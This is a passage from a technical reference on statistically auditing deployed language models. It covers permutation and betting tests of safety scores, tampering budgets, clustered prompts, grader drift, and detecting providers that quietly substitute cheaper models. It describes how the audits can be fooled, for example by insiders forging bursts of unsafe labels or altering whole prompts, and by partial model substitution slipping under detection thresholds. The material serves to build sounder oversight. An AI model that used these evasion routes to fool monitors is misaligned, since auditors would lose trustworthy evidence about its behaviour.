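| Saha and Ramdas | Each output's distribution stays within ε of the null, given earlier outputs | The null hypothesis is a known set of distributions | At any time |
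| Richter and colleagues, with τ = 2qδ | In each round, one version's score changes with probability at most δ, given earlier rounds | Both scores in a round have the same distribution if the versions are the same | At any time |
| Managoli and colleagues | A share ε of the outputs, with abstention allowed | Both distributions are known | At a sample size fixed in advance |

A limit on the rate suits tampering that is spread out, such as when an unreliable scorer mishandles about one answer in a hundred, but it doesn't cover a burst. In the betting test with q at 0.05 and δ at 1%, an insider can raise the evidence from 1 to 20 by marking 32 of the new version's safe answers unsafe within about the first 36 rounds. If the auditor had planned for 3,200 rounds, these 32 alterations would affect only 1% of the data, but the probability of an alteration during the burst is far above 1%. Saha and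 Ramdas's test has the same weakness. In the example with dangerous answers, two forged ones at the start bring the evidence to 20.3, enough for a report (both calculations are this reference's own).

Raising the rate doesn't help. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) considers leaderboards on which each record is a win or a loss for one model. A forged win has probability 1, so a test that limits the rate can allow for it only if ε is at least 1/2. The null hypothesis then includes every possible win rate, so the test can never detect a real advantage.

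Khosravi and Huo instead count the corrupted records. They cap the bets, which limits the evidence that one corrupted record could have added, and then calculate how many such records the result could withstand. An altered record can distort the evidence about twice as much as a forged one, because a tamperer who has seen the votes can turn losses into wins. The researchers simulated 5,000 votes between equally good models and inserted a burst of 20 forged wins. Ordinary betting gave a false result in 33% of runs and a test that limits the rate of corruption did so in 27%, while their test stayed below 5%. On real Chatbot Arena votes, the rankings of clearly separated models could withstand about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, or half as many altered ones.

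The same idea works for comparing two versions (this reference's own extension). Let y and z be the unsafe scores, 0 or 1, of the old and new versions in one round. The auditor fixes a bet size λ in advance and multiplies the evidence by 1 + λ(z − y) in each round. One altered score can raise the evidence by a factor of at most 1/(1 − λ). If the auditor reports a difference only when the evidence reaches 20/(1 − λ)^r, then the evidence from the unaltered scores would have reached at least 20. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% despite any r alterations, even if they come in a burst. With r = 20 and λ = 0.1, the threshold is about 165.

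This test finds a rise from 10% to 13% after about 2,600 outputs per version on average, though some audits take much longer. The corrected permutation test needs about 3,600 to find it 80% of the time. The betting test also lets the auditor keep monitoring a deployed model and stop at any point, provided r covers every alteration since monitoring began. If an insider can alter a few more scores each week, any fixed r will eventually be too small. The permutation test can measure more kinds of difference, since it works with the MMD or any other statistic of finite sensitivity, and it doesn't require a bet size suited to the expected change.

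## Which outputs may be shuffled when prompts are shared or repeated?

The running example treats each version's 1,000 outputs as independent, which is right if every output answers a new, randomly drawn prompt. But evaluators often give a model the same prompt several times. The answers resemble one another, because a prompt that produces one unsafe answer is likely to produce another. If the auditor shuffles labels freely among such outputs, the false-alarm rate can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with the data.

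Suppose the 1,000 outputs come from 100 prompts with 10 outputs each. The overall unsafe rate is still 10%, and the within-prompt correlation is 0.3, so 30% of the variance in the scores comes from differences between prompts and 70% from chance variation among answers to the same prompt. Another answer to the same prompt is then unsafe 37% of the time if the first was unsafe, and 7% of the time if it was safe. Calculations in this section without a cited source were done for this reference.

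### Free shuffling can err in either direction

Suppose first that each version gets its own 100 prompts, drawn at random from the same large collection. One version may by chance get more of the dangerous prompts, and each of those affects ten outputs. With k outputs per prompt and correlation ρ, the variance of a version's mean score grows by the factor

1 + (k − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7.

The standard deviation of the difference therefore rises from 0.0134 to 0.0258. But free shuffling scatters each prompt's outputs over both groups, so the threshold stays at about 0.022. The difference between two identical versions now exceeds that threshold in about 20% of audits instead of 5%. With 100 outputs per prompt, the false-alarm rate would be about 38%.

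If both versions answer the same 100 prompts, free shuffling makes the test too conservative. A dangerous prompt raises both unsafe rates, so its effect cancels in the difference. Only random variation in the answers remains, and the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.0112. The threshold is still 0.022, because free shuffling can put most of a dangerous prompt's outputs in one group. The false-alarm rate is therefore about 2.5%, and the test misses changes that it could have detected.

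Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found both errors in real data from 16 models, each run five times on each of 99 programming problems. Confidence intervals that treated all the runs as independent were about half the correct width for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice the correct width for performance on those 99. The median within-problem correlation was 0.744, much higher than in the example here. At that correlation, free shuffling would give about 28% false alarms with separate prompts and fewer than 0.1% with shared ones. The correlation may not carry over to safety tests, since Zhou and colleagues studied one coding benchmark at a low temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are).

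Treating repeated outputs as independent is a common mistake, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to using language models in psychology, lists it among the threats to validity. Its example is a researcher who analyses 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 people. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) instead counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. For one of its measurements, counting every row separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

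### Shuffling within a prompt

When both versions answer the same prompts, the simplest repair is to shuffle only among answers to the same prompt.

1. For each prompt, pool the ten old and ten new outputs.
2. Deal ten "old" and ten "new" labels at random among those 20 outputs, separately for each prompt.
3. Recompute the overall difference in unsafe rates.
4. Repeat B times and compute the p-value as before.

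If the versions are the same, the 20 outputs to a prompt are independent draws from one distribution, so reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. This holds however the prompts differ. Rauba and colleagues use the same reasoning when they draw several outputs under each of two conditions and shuffle them together.

Within-prompt shuffling fails if one version's answers to a prompt depend on each other. For example, a provider might store its first answer to a prompt and return it whenever the prompt is repeated. An auditor who sends each prompt ten times to each version then gets ten copies of one answer from each, and the test raises a false alarm in about a third of audits.

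### Swapping the versions prompt by prompt

A more cautious method keeps each version's ten outputs to a prompt together.

1. For each prompt, subtract the old version's mean score from the new version's.
2. Average these differences over the prompts.
3. Toss a coin for each prompt, and reverse the sign of its difference if the coin lands heads.
4. Recompute the average, repeat B times and compute the p-value.

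Reversing the sign of a prompt's difference is the same as swapping the two versions' results on that prompt. With five prompts and differences of 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, there are 32 combinations of signs. Three of them give an average at least as large as the observed 0.18, so p = 3/32, or about 0.09.

The method requires only that, if the versions are the same, swapping their results on any prompt leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Stored answers don't break this as long as the provider stores them the same way for both versions. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) uses such a test to compare a model's answers to clean prompts with its answers to prompts that contain language errors. Most of its questions appear twice, once with the answer options in each order, and the test swaps the two results for each of these questions together.

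### Shuffling whole clusters

If the versions answered different prompts, the auditor cannot swap outputs within a prompt but can shuffle the version labels among the 200 prompts, keeping all ten outputs to a prompt together. This requires that the prompts were assigned to the versions at random. If the old version was tested on last year's prompts and the new one on this year's, no shuffle can separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the prompts.

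*Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) describes the general rule for data in nested groups, developed for brain imaging studies of siblings and twins. Groups can be swapped with each other only if they have the same size and the same internal dependence. So a prompt with ten outputs can't be swapped with a prompt that has five.

The table compares the methods in the 100-prompt example. The last column is for an update that raises every prompt's unsafe probability by three percentage points.

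| Prompts | What the auditor shuffles | False-alarm rate | Rise found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different for each version | Single outputs, freely | 20% | not comparable |
| Different for each version | Whole prompts | 5% | 31% |
| Same for both versions | Single outputs, freely | 2.5% | 70% |
| Same for both versions | Single outputs, within a prompt | 5% | 79% |
| Same for both versions | The two versions' results on a prompt | 5% | 78% |

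Using the same prompts for both versions therefore matters far more than the choice between the last two methods. With separate prompts, even unlimited answers per prompt would lower the standard deviation only from 0.0258 to 0.0232, because chance differences between the two sets of prompts would remain.

Clusters can also matter when the versions share their prompts. If the auditor asks ten questions in one conversation, an early answer can influence all the later ones, so the auditor should swap whole conversations. An auditor who is unsure how far the dependence reaches can choose the larger unit. *DOMIC* (2026) makes this point about time-ordered data: shuffling blocks when it would have been safe to shuffle single observations reduces power but doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, provided the block length is fixed in advance.

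With very few clusters, the test can't produce a significant result. Four clusters allow only 16 combinations of swaps, so p can't reliably fall below 1/16, and a test at the 5% level needs at least five clusters. Formulas for clustered standard errors instead underestimate uncertainty when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for these formulas.

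### Standard errors for paired and clustered questions

Many evaluators use standard errors instead of shuffles. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set. It recommends pairing the two models' scores on each question and analysing the differences. If the models tend to score low on the same questions, the average difference varies less than it would if their scores were independent. In the paper's example, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, pairing reduces the variance by a third.

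When questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage, Miller adds up the differences within each group before measuring their spread. Let dᵢ be the difference on question i, d̄ the average difference and n the number of questions. His clustered standard error is

(1/n) × √( Σ over clusters of (Σ over questions in the cluster of (dᵢ − d̄))² ).

Swapping whole clusters at random produces averages whose standard deviation has the same formula, but without d̄. The two methods therefore nearly agree when there are many clusters and the average difference is small.

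Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models' scores. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in many languages. On another reading test, RACE-H, it was only 1.10 times as large. If two identical versions answered questions about separate sets of passages and the ratio were 3.05, free shuffling would raise a false alarm about 29% of the time.

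The permutation test checks whether the versions behave identically on the auditor's prompts. Miller's method tests for a difference in their average scores over the larger set of questions, and it allows one version to be better on some questions and worse on others. An auditor who wants to test for a difference in those averages by swapping should swap whole clusters, because a version that improves on one question probably improves on its translations too. The false-alarm guarantee is then exact only if, within each cluster, a difference of any given size is equally likely to favor either version.

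An audit may also compare more than two versions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's analysis to that case. In a simulation with four equally good models, testing all six pairs at the 5% level gave at least one false alarm 19% of the time. A single overall test that accounted for the shared questions gave a false alarm 5.2% of the time. The paper also compares six real models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for the number of comparisons, and three did afterwards. Accounting for the shared questions lowered the p-value of the overall test from 0.013 to 0.0005.

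The auditor can do the same by shuffling all the version labels within each prompt and using the largest difference between any two versions as the statistic. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks language models by how well their code performs, similarly shuffles within each problem to test whether the programming language changes the ranking.

### Graders

Graders can make two identical versions score differently. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored the same texts on several measures. On average, differences between the texts explained only 34.4% of the variation in the scores. The rest came from differences between the graders, some consistent across texts and some specific to particular texts.

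Suppose an auditor scores the old version's outputs in March and the new version's in June, and the grading model was updated in between. If the June grader marks 20 more of the safe answers unsafe, the false-alarm rate in the original running example rises to 41%, just as it did when an insider altered 20 outputs. Restricting shuffles to outputs scored by the same grader can't fix this, because each grader scored only one version. The auditor has to score the old outputs again, mixed with the new ones in random order and without version labels. Even a strict or erratic grader then treats both versions alike, so within-prompt shuffling is valid again.

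If several graders share the work, the auditor can shuffle only among outputs that share both a prompt and a grader. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) proves that shuffling within these groups keeps the false-alarm guarantee however much the groups differ. Shuffling this way also stops differences between graders from raising the threshold.

Mixed batches don't help if the grader can see which version wrote each answer, because the grader could then favour one version, which is label-dependent tampering even if the grader means well.

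### Why the permitted shuffles must form a group

If an auditor restricts the shuffles, the permitted ones must form a mathematical group: leaving every output in place is permitted, every permitted shuffle can be undone by a permitted one, and doing two permitted shuffles in a row is the same as doing a single permitted one. Swaps within prompts meet these conditions, and so do the other repairs above.

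Hemerik and Goeman show where the proof needs the permitted shuffles to form a group. The test sets its threshold using the list of all arrangements that these shuffles can produce from the data. If the shuffles form a group, starting from any other arrangement on the list gives the same list and therefore the same threshold. At most 5% of the arrangements have a test statistic above that threshold. When the versions are the same, the true arrangement is equally likely to be any of those on the list, so its statistic exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. Without a group, each arrangement can have a different list and threshold, and far more than 5% of arrangements can have statistics above their own thresholds.

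The balanced shuffles described earlier, which give each new set of outputs equal numbers from both original sets, don't form a mathematical group. Suppose each version has two outputs and all four scores are different. If the new version has the two highest scores, every balanced shuffle gives it one high and one low score, so the difference between versions shrinks. With 999 random balanced shuffles, p is then 0.001. This happens in one of every six audits of identical versions, so a 5% test has a false-alarm rate of about 17%.

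Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Monte Carlo testing*, proved that the damage is limited when there are many outputs. If the versions are the same and each has the same number of outputs, then for balanced shuffles

P(p ≤ α) ≤ 2α(1 − 1/b) + 2/b,

where b is at most one less than the total number of outputs and is usually expected to equal that. With 2,000 outputs, b is 1,999, and a test at the 5% level has a false-alarm rate of at most 10.1%. At very strict levels the second term takes over: at 0.1%, the bound is 0.3%, three times the intended rate. The factor of two arises because the p-value from balanced shuffles is almost an average of several valid p-values, and such an average can fall below α up to twice as often as a valid p-value does.

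Other restrictions can fail much more badly. If an auditor lets outputs move only between prompts on similar topics, two permitted moves in a row may add up to one that is not permitted, because prompt A can resemble B, and B can resemble C, without A resembling C. Barber and Ramdas construct such an example with n observations in which p is as small as 1/n about 18% of the time. They fix this by performing two random shuffles in a row, each limited to half the distance, which brings the false-alarm rate back to at most 2α. It is simpler to sort the prompts into separate topics beforehand and shuffle only within each topic.

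The auditor must not use the version labels to form the groups within which outputs are shuffled (*Restricted Block Permutation for Two-Sample Testing*, 2025). If tampering is possible, the auditor shouldn't use the outputs either, because altering one output could then move others into a different group.

### The correction still works with restricted shuffles

The corrected test can use the same margin of 2rΔ when shuffles are restricted, because Kim and Schrab define Δ over all permutations, which include any smaller set. By the same proof as before, whenever the corrected test reports a difference, the ordinary restricted test would have reported one on the clean outputs. That ordinary test raises false alarms at most 5% of the time if the permitted shuffles form a group and leave the distribution of the clean outputs unchanged. Schrab and Kim assume that the clean outputs are exchangeable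 under every permutation, but the proof needs only this weaker symmetry. Adding the margin to an unrestricted shuffle would not be a safe substitute, because with separate prompts there would be no guarantee that the combined effect of dependence and tampering stays within the margin.

### Counting altered prompts

Each unit of the budget r must cover everything the tamperer can alter at once. Someone who rewrites a prompt before it reaches the new version can change all ten answers to it. In a paired test with m prompts and scores between 0 and 1, changing one version's results on one prompt moves the average difference by at most 1/m, but changing both versions' results can move it by 2/m, because the difference on that prompt can go from −1 to 1.

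| What someone alters, with 100 prompts and 10 outputs per prompt | Largest effect on the difference (Δ) | Margin for one alteration (2Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| One output | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| One version's outputs to one prompt | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Both versions' outputs to one prompt | 0.02 | 0.04 |

A budget of 20 outputs therefore covers two prompts if the tamperer can alter outputs from only one version, and one prompt if they can alter outputs from both.

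Confusing outputs with prompts when setting the margin either breaks the test's guarantee or reduces its power. If an auditor expects two altered prompts and sets r to 2, but uses the Δ of 0.001 that applies to single outputs, the margin is only 0.004. An insider who makes all the new version's answers to two harmless prompts unsafe raises the difference by 0.02, and the within-prompt test then gives a false alarm in about 39% of audits. Conversely, if an auditor expects 20 scattered outputs to change but counts them as 20 whole prompts, the margin rises to 0.4 and the test misses almost every realistic change.

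To withstand both kinds of tampering, with *a* outputs and *b* prompts altered in one version, the auditor needs a margin of 2(*a*/1,000 + *b*/100). A single edit to the instructions that accompany every prompt, or to the grader's scoring rules for one version, can change all 1,000 scores, so no useful margin covers it.

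## What if an honest deployment does not reproduce its own output distribution?

A permutation test checks whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution. An auditor often has a narrower question, such as whether the provider changed the model or whether the model's answers became more harmful on average. These questions can have different answers even if nobody tampers with the data. For example, a provider who changes the temperature can shift the distribution of every output while serving the same model. The corrected test can't account for a shift that may affect every output.

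### Equal averages, different distributions

In the running example, every score is 0 or 1, so two versions with the same unsafe rate have the same distribution of scores. A test of equal distributions is therefore also a test of equal averages. With graded scores, two versions can have the same average but different distributions.

Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and Asymptotically Robust Permutation Tests*, worked out what a permutation test of the difference in means does in this case. Let the old version have m outputs with variance σ²(P) and the new one n outputs with variance σ²(Q). If the means are equal, the true variance of the difference is

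σ²(P)/m + σ²(Q)/n.

Shuffling mixes both versions' outputs in both groups. In large samples the shuffled differences have the variance of the pooled outputs times (1/m + 1/n), which works out as

σ²(P)/n + σ²(Q)/m.

The two formulas have the sample sizes swapped, so they agree if m = n or if the variances are equal. Otherwise, the threshold is too low when the smaller sample has the larger variance, and too high when the larger sample does.

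Suppose the auditor has 1,000 old outputs whose harm scores average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 200 new outputs, of which 10% on average score 1 and the rest 0. The new scores also average 0.1, but their standard deviation is 0.3. The difference between the two sample averages has a standard deviation of 0.021 across audits, but only 0.012 across shuffles, so a test at the 5% level wrongly reports an increase in harm in about 18% of audits. With 200 old outputs and 1,000 new ones, it would do so in about 0.1% of audits, but would also miss many real increases (this reference's own calculations, using a normal approximation).

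A report in the first case is correct that the distributions differ, but it misleads anyone who reads it as a rise in average harm. Chung and Romano point out that the test can even indicate a rise when the true average has fallen slightly.

The easiest remedy is to collect the same number of outputs from each version. Another is to studentise the statistic by dividing the difference in means by its estimated standard error, √(S²(old)/m + S²(new)/n), and recomputing the difference and the standard error in every shuffle. The studentised test keeps its exact guarantee when the distributions are identical, and in large samples its false-alarm rate also approaches 5% when only the means are equal.

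Medians are harder to compare because equal sample sizes don't help. In a simulation with two normal distributions of different spread and 401 observations from each, the ordinary test of medians gave false alarms 22.5% of the time and the studentised test 5.3%. With 13 and 21 observations, the studentised test still gave false alarms 14.6% of the time.

Studentising is hard to combine with the correction for tampering. If all the old scores are 0 and all the new ones are 1, the standard error is zero and the statistic is infinite, so the sensitivity Δ has no finite bound. An auditor who is worried about tampering and wants to compare averages should use samples of equal size and the plain difference in means (this reference's own inference).

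### Honest services that fail the test

When the test compares whole texts instead of scores, small technical details can change the result. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a service for which the MMD test reported a difference every time. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, and the kernel compared answers character by character. Once the researchers put the space back, the test reported a difference in 21% of runs.

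The same researchers compared three models running on one type of graphics processor with the same models on another type. At the 5% level, the MMD test indicated a difference in 8% to 14% of runs, and their own rank test did so in 6% to 9%. The rank test uses 100 prompts with 100 local answers each, scores every answer by how highly the local model ranks its tokens, and checks whether the service's answers fall evenly among the local ones. It is unclear how much of the excess over 5% came from the hardware and how much from approximations in the tests. Averaged over substitution rates from 0 to 100%, the rank test detected a 4-bit compressed version of Gemma 2 9B in 39% of runs, while the MMD test detected it in 21%. Neither test could detect the 8-bit version.

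Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token and so should give the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. Over 100 prompts, answers from several commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same two models. The researchers attribute this to small differences in the processors' arithmetic and to differences in the providers' software.

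They also warn that the MMD between honest deployments of the same model can be large, even with a reputable provider such as Together.ai. They base this on Gao and colleagues' audit of 31 Llama services, which only partly supports the claim. Together's services passed the audit, and the company had disclosed that it compressed models. Still, on coding prompts at the 1% level, the test rejected one of Together's services in 27% of repetitions and Meta's own full-precision weights in 10%.

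The same audit also shows that a large distance alone can't distinguish a different model from a different sampling setting. On one set of prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, was. Perplexity's answers looked less varied than the reference answers, which a lower temperature could explain. In a separate experiment, the test detected a change of temperature from 1 to 0.5 in every run.

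Output distributions also depend on the conversation so far. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, used an MMD test to compare nine models' answers late in a long conversation with their answers in new conversations. The test rejected each honest model in at least 55% of repetitions. When asked for a random digit, one model answered "3" in 94% of new conversations and "7" in 77% of long ones.

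Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask services to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours and compare the frequencies with those of a trusted service. With 250 requests, the test usually detected a complete substitution. For some models, however, it also rejected the correct model after even a minor configuration change. The researchers conclude that such a test alone can't distinguish a substituted model from added tools, retrieval or other changes in the service.

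### Substitution in part of the traffic

A dishonest provider can answer some requests with a cheaper model and the rest with the advertised one. The outputs then follow Huber contamination, but here the auditor wants to detect the contamination rather than tolerate it. If 20 of 200 answers come from the substitute and the auditor has set r to 20, the corrected test treats them as permissible tampering. No test that tolerates that much tampering could reliably detect them. The auditor should therefore set r to cover only alterations by people who handle the outputs after the provider returns them.

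Even a test that tolerates no contamination can miss partial substitution. Cai and colleagues mixed outputs of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with outputs of their 8-bit versions and applied the MMD test at the 5% level. When 20% of the outputs came from the 8-bit versions, power fell to about 5%, roughly the test's false positive rate.

### A null hypothesis with many legitimate settings

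An auditor can widen the null hypothesis to include every deployment that counts as honest. Gao and colleagues used two references, Meta's weights at full precision and at half precision, and reported a difference only if the service differed significantly from both. If the service matches either reference, the test against that reference gives a false alarm at no more than the chosen rate, and requiring a second rejection cannot raise that rate. The procedure has less power than a single test, because it detects a changed model only when both tests reject.

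*API-TAIL* (Mei et al., 2026) extends the idea to between 16 and 19 configurations. Providers choose temperatures, rules that exclude unlikely tokens, penalties for repeating words, and default system prompts (instructions that the user doesn't see), usually without documenting them. A test based on averages has to tolerate the largest shift that any of these choices can cause. In a hypothetical example, legitimate settings move an average score by up to 0.05, while a substitute model whose score is 0.2 higher answers 10% of requests. The substitution moves the average by only 0.02, well within the 0.05 that the test has to tolerate.

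The researchers' test therefore removes any shift common to the whole batch, then looks for individual answers that are still unusual. It requires the weights of the advertised model.

1. Run the model on each returned answer and compute the surprisal of every token, which is minus the logarithm of its probability at temperature T. The more unlikely the token, the higher its surprisal.
2. Subtract the surprisal that the model would produce on average at that position, add up the results over the answer, and divide by the standard deviation of the sum. Call this z(T).
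3. Choose the temperature that brings the sum of z(T) over all the answers closest to zero.
4. Count the answers with z above 3 at that temperature.
5. Flag the service if the count exceeds a threshold τ.

For each configuration on the list, the auditor generates answers locally, simulates many honest audits and records the 95th percentile of the count. The auditor then sets τ to the highest of these percentiles, so a service that uses any listed configuration exceeds τ at most 5% of the time.

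The researchers tested this on 26 honest services from independent providers, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and 9 for Gemma-4-31B. They simulated substitution by mixing locally generated answers with real answers from other models. The table shows results for 200 requests, with 10% answered by the previous Qwen release or by a cheaper relative of the Gemma model.

| Advertised model and longest answer | Highest false-alarm rate of any honest service | Power |
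|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 30 tokens | 3.5% | 33% |
| Qwen, 400 tokens | 0.2% | 69% |
| Gemma, 30 tokens | 0.3% | 89% |
| Gemma, 400 tokens | 6.9% | 100% |

The 6.9% is above the 5% that holds for configurations on the list, because only the providers knew their real settings. It is below the 10% maximum the researchers had set.

They also adapted the MMD and rank tests and recalibrated both to the same list. With 200 requests and short answers, neither test had any power against the main substitutes at 10% substitution. In a separate check on Qwen with more answers per prompt, the MMD test detected nothing even at 25% substitution. The comparison doesn't cover long answers, where both older tests might do better.

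API-TAIL can also miss substitutions. When the previous Qwen release came from its developer's platform and gave long answers, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and 25% substitution. False alarms depend on the list. Without the penalty settings, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own honest service in 27% of audits with short answers. It flagged a provider that documents adding its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Services that stored the weights at 4-bit precision all passed on short answers, but on long ones the false-alarm rate reached 52.5% for one that also added a system prompt and ignored the requested temperature. The auditor has to decide whether such a service counts as honest before choosing the list.

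The test doesn't protect against forged answers either. The thresholds ranged from 5 to 8 odd answers out of 200, so an insider could trigger a false alarm by replacing nine answers with suitably odd text (this reference's own inference).

### Making the two samples comparable

An auditor who controls how outputs are collected can avoid much of this problem. Suppose a provider changes a default setting after the first week, and the unsafe rate of both versions rises from 10% to 12%. If the auditor collects 1,000 outputs from the old version in the first week and 1,000 from the new version in the second, the ordinary test gives a false alarm about as often as when an insider alters 20 outputs (this reference's own calculation).

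The auditor can fix this by interleaving the requests. For each prompt, the auditor sends one request to each version, a few seconds apart, and tosses a coin to decide which goes first.

1. If the versions are the same and the provider treats their requests alike, the answers don't depend on how the coin fell.
2. Given the answers, heads and tails are therefore still equally likely.
3. Swapping the two versions' answers to any prompt leaves the joint distribution unchanged, as the prompt-by-prompt test of the previous section requires.

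The provider's settings can drift in any way during the audit without breaking the symmetry, which comes from the auditor's coin flips.

To check a reseller against the official service, Tian similarly advises sending the same conversation to both within the same minute. His test ranks the reseller's reply among four official replies at each of four turns. It flagged 5.6% of 160 honest conversations and 81% of those in which another model had taken over. In an earlier run, he collected the official replies two to four days late, and the test flagged 3 of 24 honest conversations. This is weak evidence that the delay caused more false flags, since a test that flags 5% of honest conversations would flag three or more of 24 about 12% of the time (this reference's own calculation). But the precaution takes little effort, and it is a reason not to reuse stored reference answers, which Miao and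 colleagues do to save money.

Interleaving doesn't help if the two versions run under different settings throughout. The auditor should state the temperature, token limits, penalties and system prompt in every request, and use the same provider and, where possible, the same hardware. Some services ignore these settings. Mei and colleagues checked whether services applied the requested temperature by sending 20 prompts at temperatures 0 and 1 and testing whether the answers differed in their first 16 tokens. For models with public weights, the auditor can run both versions on one machine. Cai and colleagues suggest that providers run models inside trusted execution environments, hardware that can prove which model and software it is running. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced throughput by less than 3%.

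The choice of score can also reduce false rejections. Tian compared a score from a classifier trained to recognise models with one based on the probability of the text. When he changed only the temperature of an honest model, the probability score led to a rejection in every conversation. With the classifier's score, harmless changes like this led to rejections in at most 14% of conversations. An auditor who only cares about unsafe answers can test only the safety score, so that a missing space or a new style matters only if it changes that score.

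Before comparing the versions, the auditor should compare the old version with itself, using the same accounts, timing and scorer as in the real audit. If this self-test finds a difference more often than it should, something other than the update is causing it. Passing once is weak evidence of stability, because with 1,000 outputs per batch the self-test would miss a drift of two percentage points about 59% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,000 outputs per batch (this reference's own calculations). The self-test also has to reproduce whatever differs between the two arms of the audit. For example, if the new version runs on newer processors, the auditor can't measure the effect of the hardware by comparing two batches from the old processors.

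If the self-tests show that results vary from day to day and the auditor can't interleave, the auditor can shuffle whole days. The auditor assigns days to versions at random and keeps each day's outputs together when relabelling. With four days per version, there are 70 possible relabellings, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 1.4%.

### Why the data can't certify exchangeability

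A check for exchangeability can find particular violations in the collected outputs, such as scores that rise over time, but it can't rule out every violation. The permutation test may therefore be invalid even if it is run only on outputs that pass.

Suppose a procedure can certify a single dataset as exchangeable, and that it wrongly certifies data from a non-exchangeable source at most 5% of the time.

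1. Take any dataset x in which at least two outputs differ.
2. Imagine a source that always produces exactly x, in that order. It isn't exchangeable, because reordering the outputs gives a sequence that the source never produces.
3. The procedure may therefore certify x at most 5% of the time.
4. This holds for every such dataset, including all those that a truly exchangeable source produces. So the procedure certifies those at most 5% of the time too.

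A source that always repeats one sequence is artificial, and an auditor can rule it out by assuming, for example, that the outputs are independent. The certificate then depends on that assumption, which the data can't establish for the same reason.

A further problem is that the false-alarm guarantee may not hold when a check is used to choose the shuffles. *DOMIC*, a method for finding changes in time series, uses a diagnostic to decide between shuffling single observations and shuffling blocks. The paper states that the guarantee is unproven for a scheme chosen this way. An auditor can avoid the problem by running such checks on the self-test data and fixing the choice of shuffles before collecting the audit outputs.

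## How should an auditor set and report the tampering budget?

The corrected test keeps its false-alarm rate only if nobody altered more than r outputs, and the other robust tests need a similar limit. An auditor can't determine this limit from the outputs alone, because forged unsafe answers can look exactly like real ones. The auditor can either set a limit by checking some outputs against a trusted source, or leave r open and report how much tampering it would take to explain the result. Uncited calculations in this section are original to this report.

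### What does a wrong guess cost?

Vallinayagam and colleagues studied wrong guesses for tests between two known distributions. Their main example has three kinds of answer. With a contamination rate of 1%, the probabilities are:

| Answer | Certified version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 58% |
| C | 0% | 2% |

On clean data, a single C is enough to show that the model has changed. But a tamperer who can shift 1% of the probability in either distribution can make C appear in 1% of both versions' answers, so C no longer helps the tester distinguish them. If the tamperer can shift slightly less than 1%, C stays a little more common in the changed version and is still useful. The tester will therefore discard good evidence if they overestimate the contamination, and trust evidence that the tamperer can forge if they underestimate it.

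How much this matters depends on the contamination rate ε. In the general example, the changed version gives the three answers with probabilities 1/2 − 10ε, 1/2 + 8ε and 2ε.

| Contamination rate ε | Data needed if the tester assumes ε but the true rate is 10% lower | Underestimate of ε at which the test fails completely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.05 times as much | 93% |
| 0.01% | 2.6 times as much | 27% |
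| 0.0001% | about 160 times as much | 6% |

"Fails completely" means that, as the sample grows, the test almost always reports a change in the certified version. At 1%, a rough guess does little harm in this example. The severe failures occur at rates so low that even the best test needs a million answers or more. A rough guess could do more harm with other pairs of distributions.

The theorems don't cover permutation tests, which have to work without knowing either distribution. The corrected test is also sensitive to overestimates of r when r grows with the sample. In the earlier example of a rise from 10% to 15%, raising r from 2% to 2.4% of the sample multiplied the data needed by about 25.

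Slightly underestimating the tampering budget has a limited effect at ordinary sample sizes. If someone alters k more outputs than the budget allows, the proof of the corrected test still holds with the clean threshold lowered by 2kΔ, where Δ is the sensitivity. In the running example, five extra alterations can raise the false-alarm rate to at most about 18%, and the actual rate is far lower because the margin is larger than it needs to be.

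Vallinayagam and colleagues also compared kinds of contamination. They found that, up to a constant factor, withstanding total variation contamination at rate ε takes no more data than withstanding either Huber contamination at rate 2ε or subtractive contamination, in which someone selectively deletes outputs, at a rate slightly above 2ε. For permutation tests, only the control of false alarms carries over. Under all three kinds of contamination at rate ε, one can produce the contaminated outputs from clean ones by changing each with probability at most ε, so a budget comfortably above the expected number of changes controls false alarms under all three. Nobody has proved that the amounts of data permutation tests need also match.

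Their finding that a tamperer gains little from seeing the data doesn't hold for every problem. In Canonne and colleagues' tests on long lists of numbers, no constant rescaling of ε makes up for the advantage of seeing the data.

### Setting the budget with a spot check

Suppose the auditor has 2,000 outputs, picks 300 of them at random and verifies each one. If K of the 2,000 are altered, the chance that the check misses them all is

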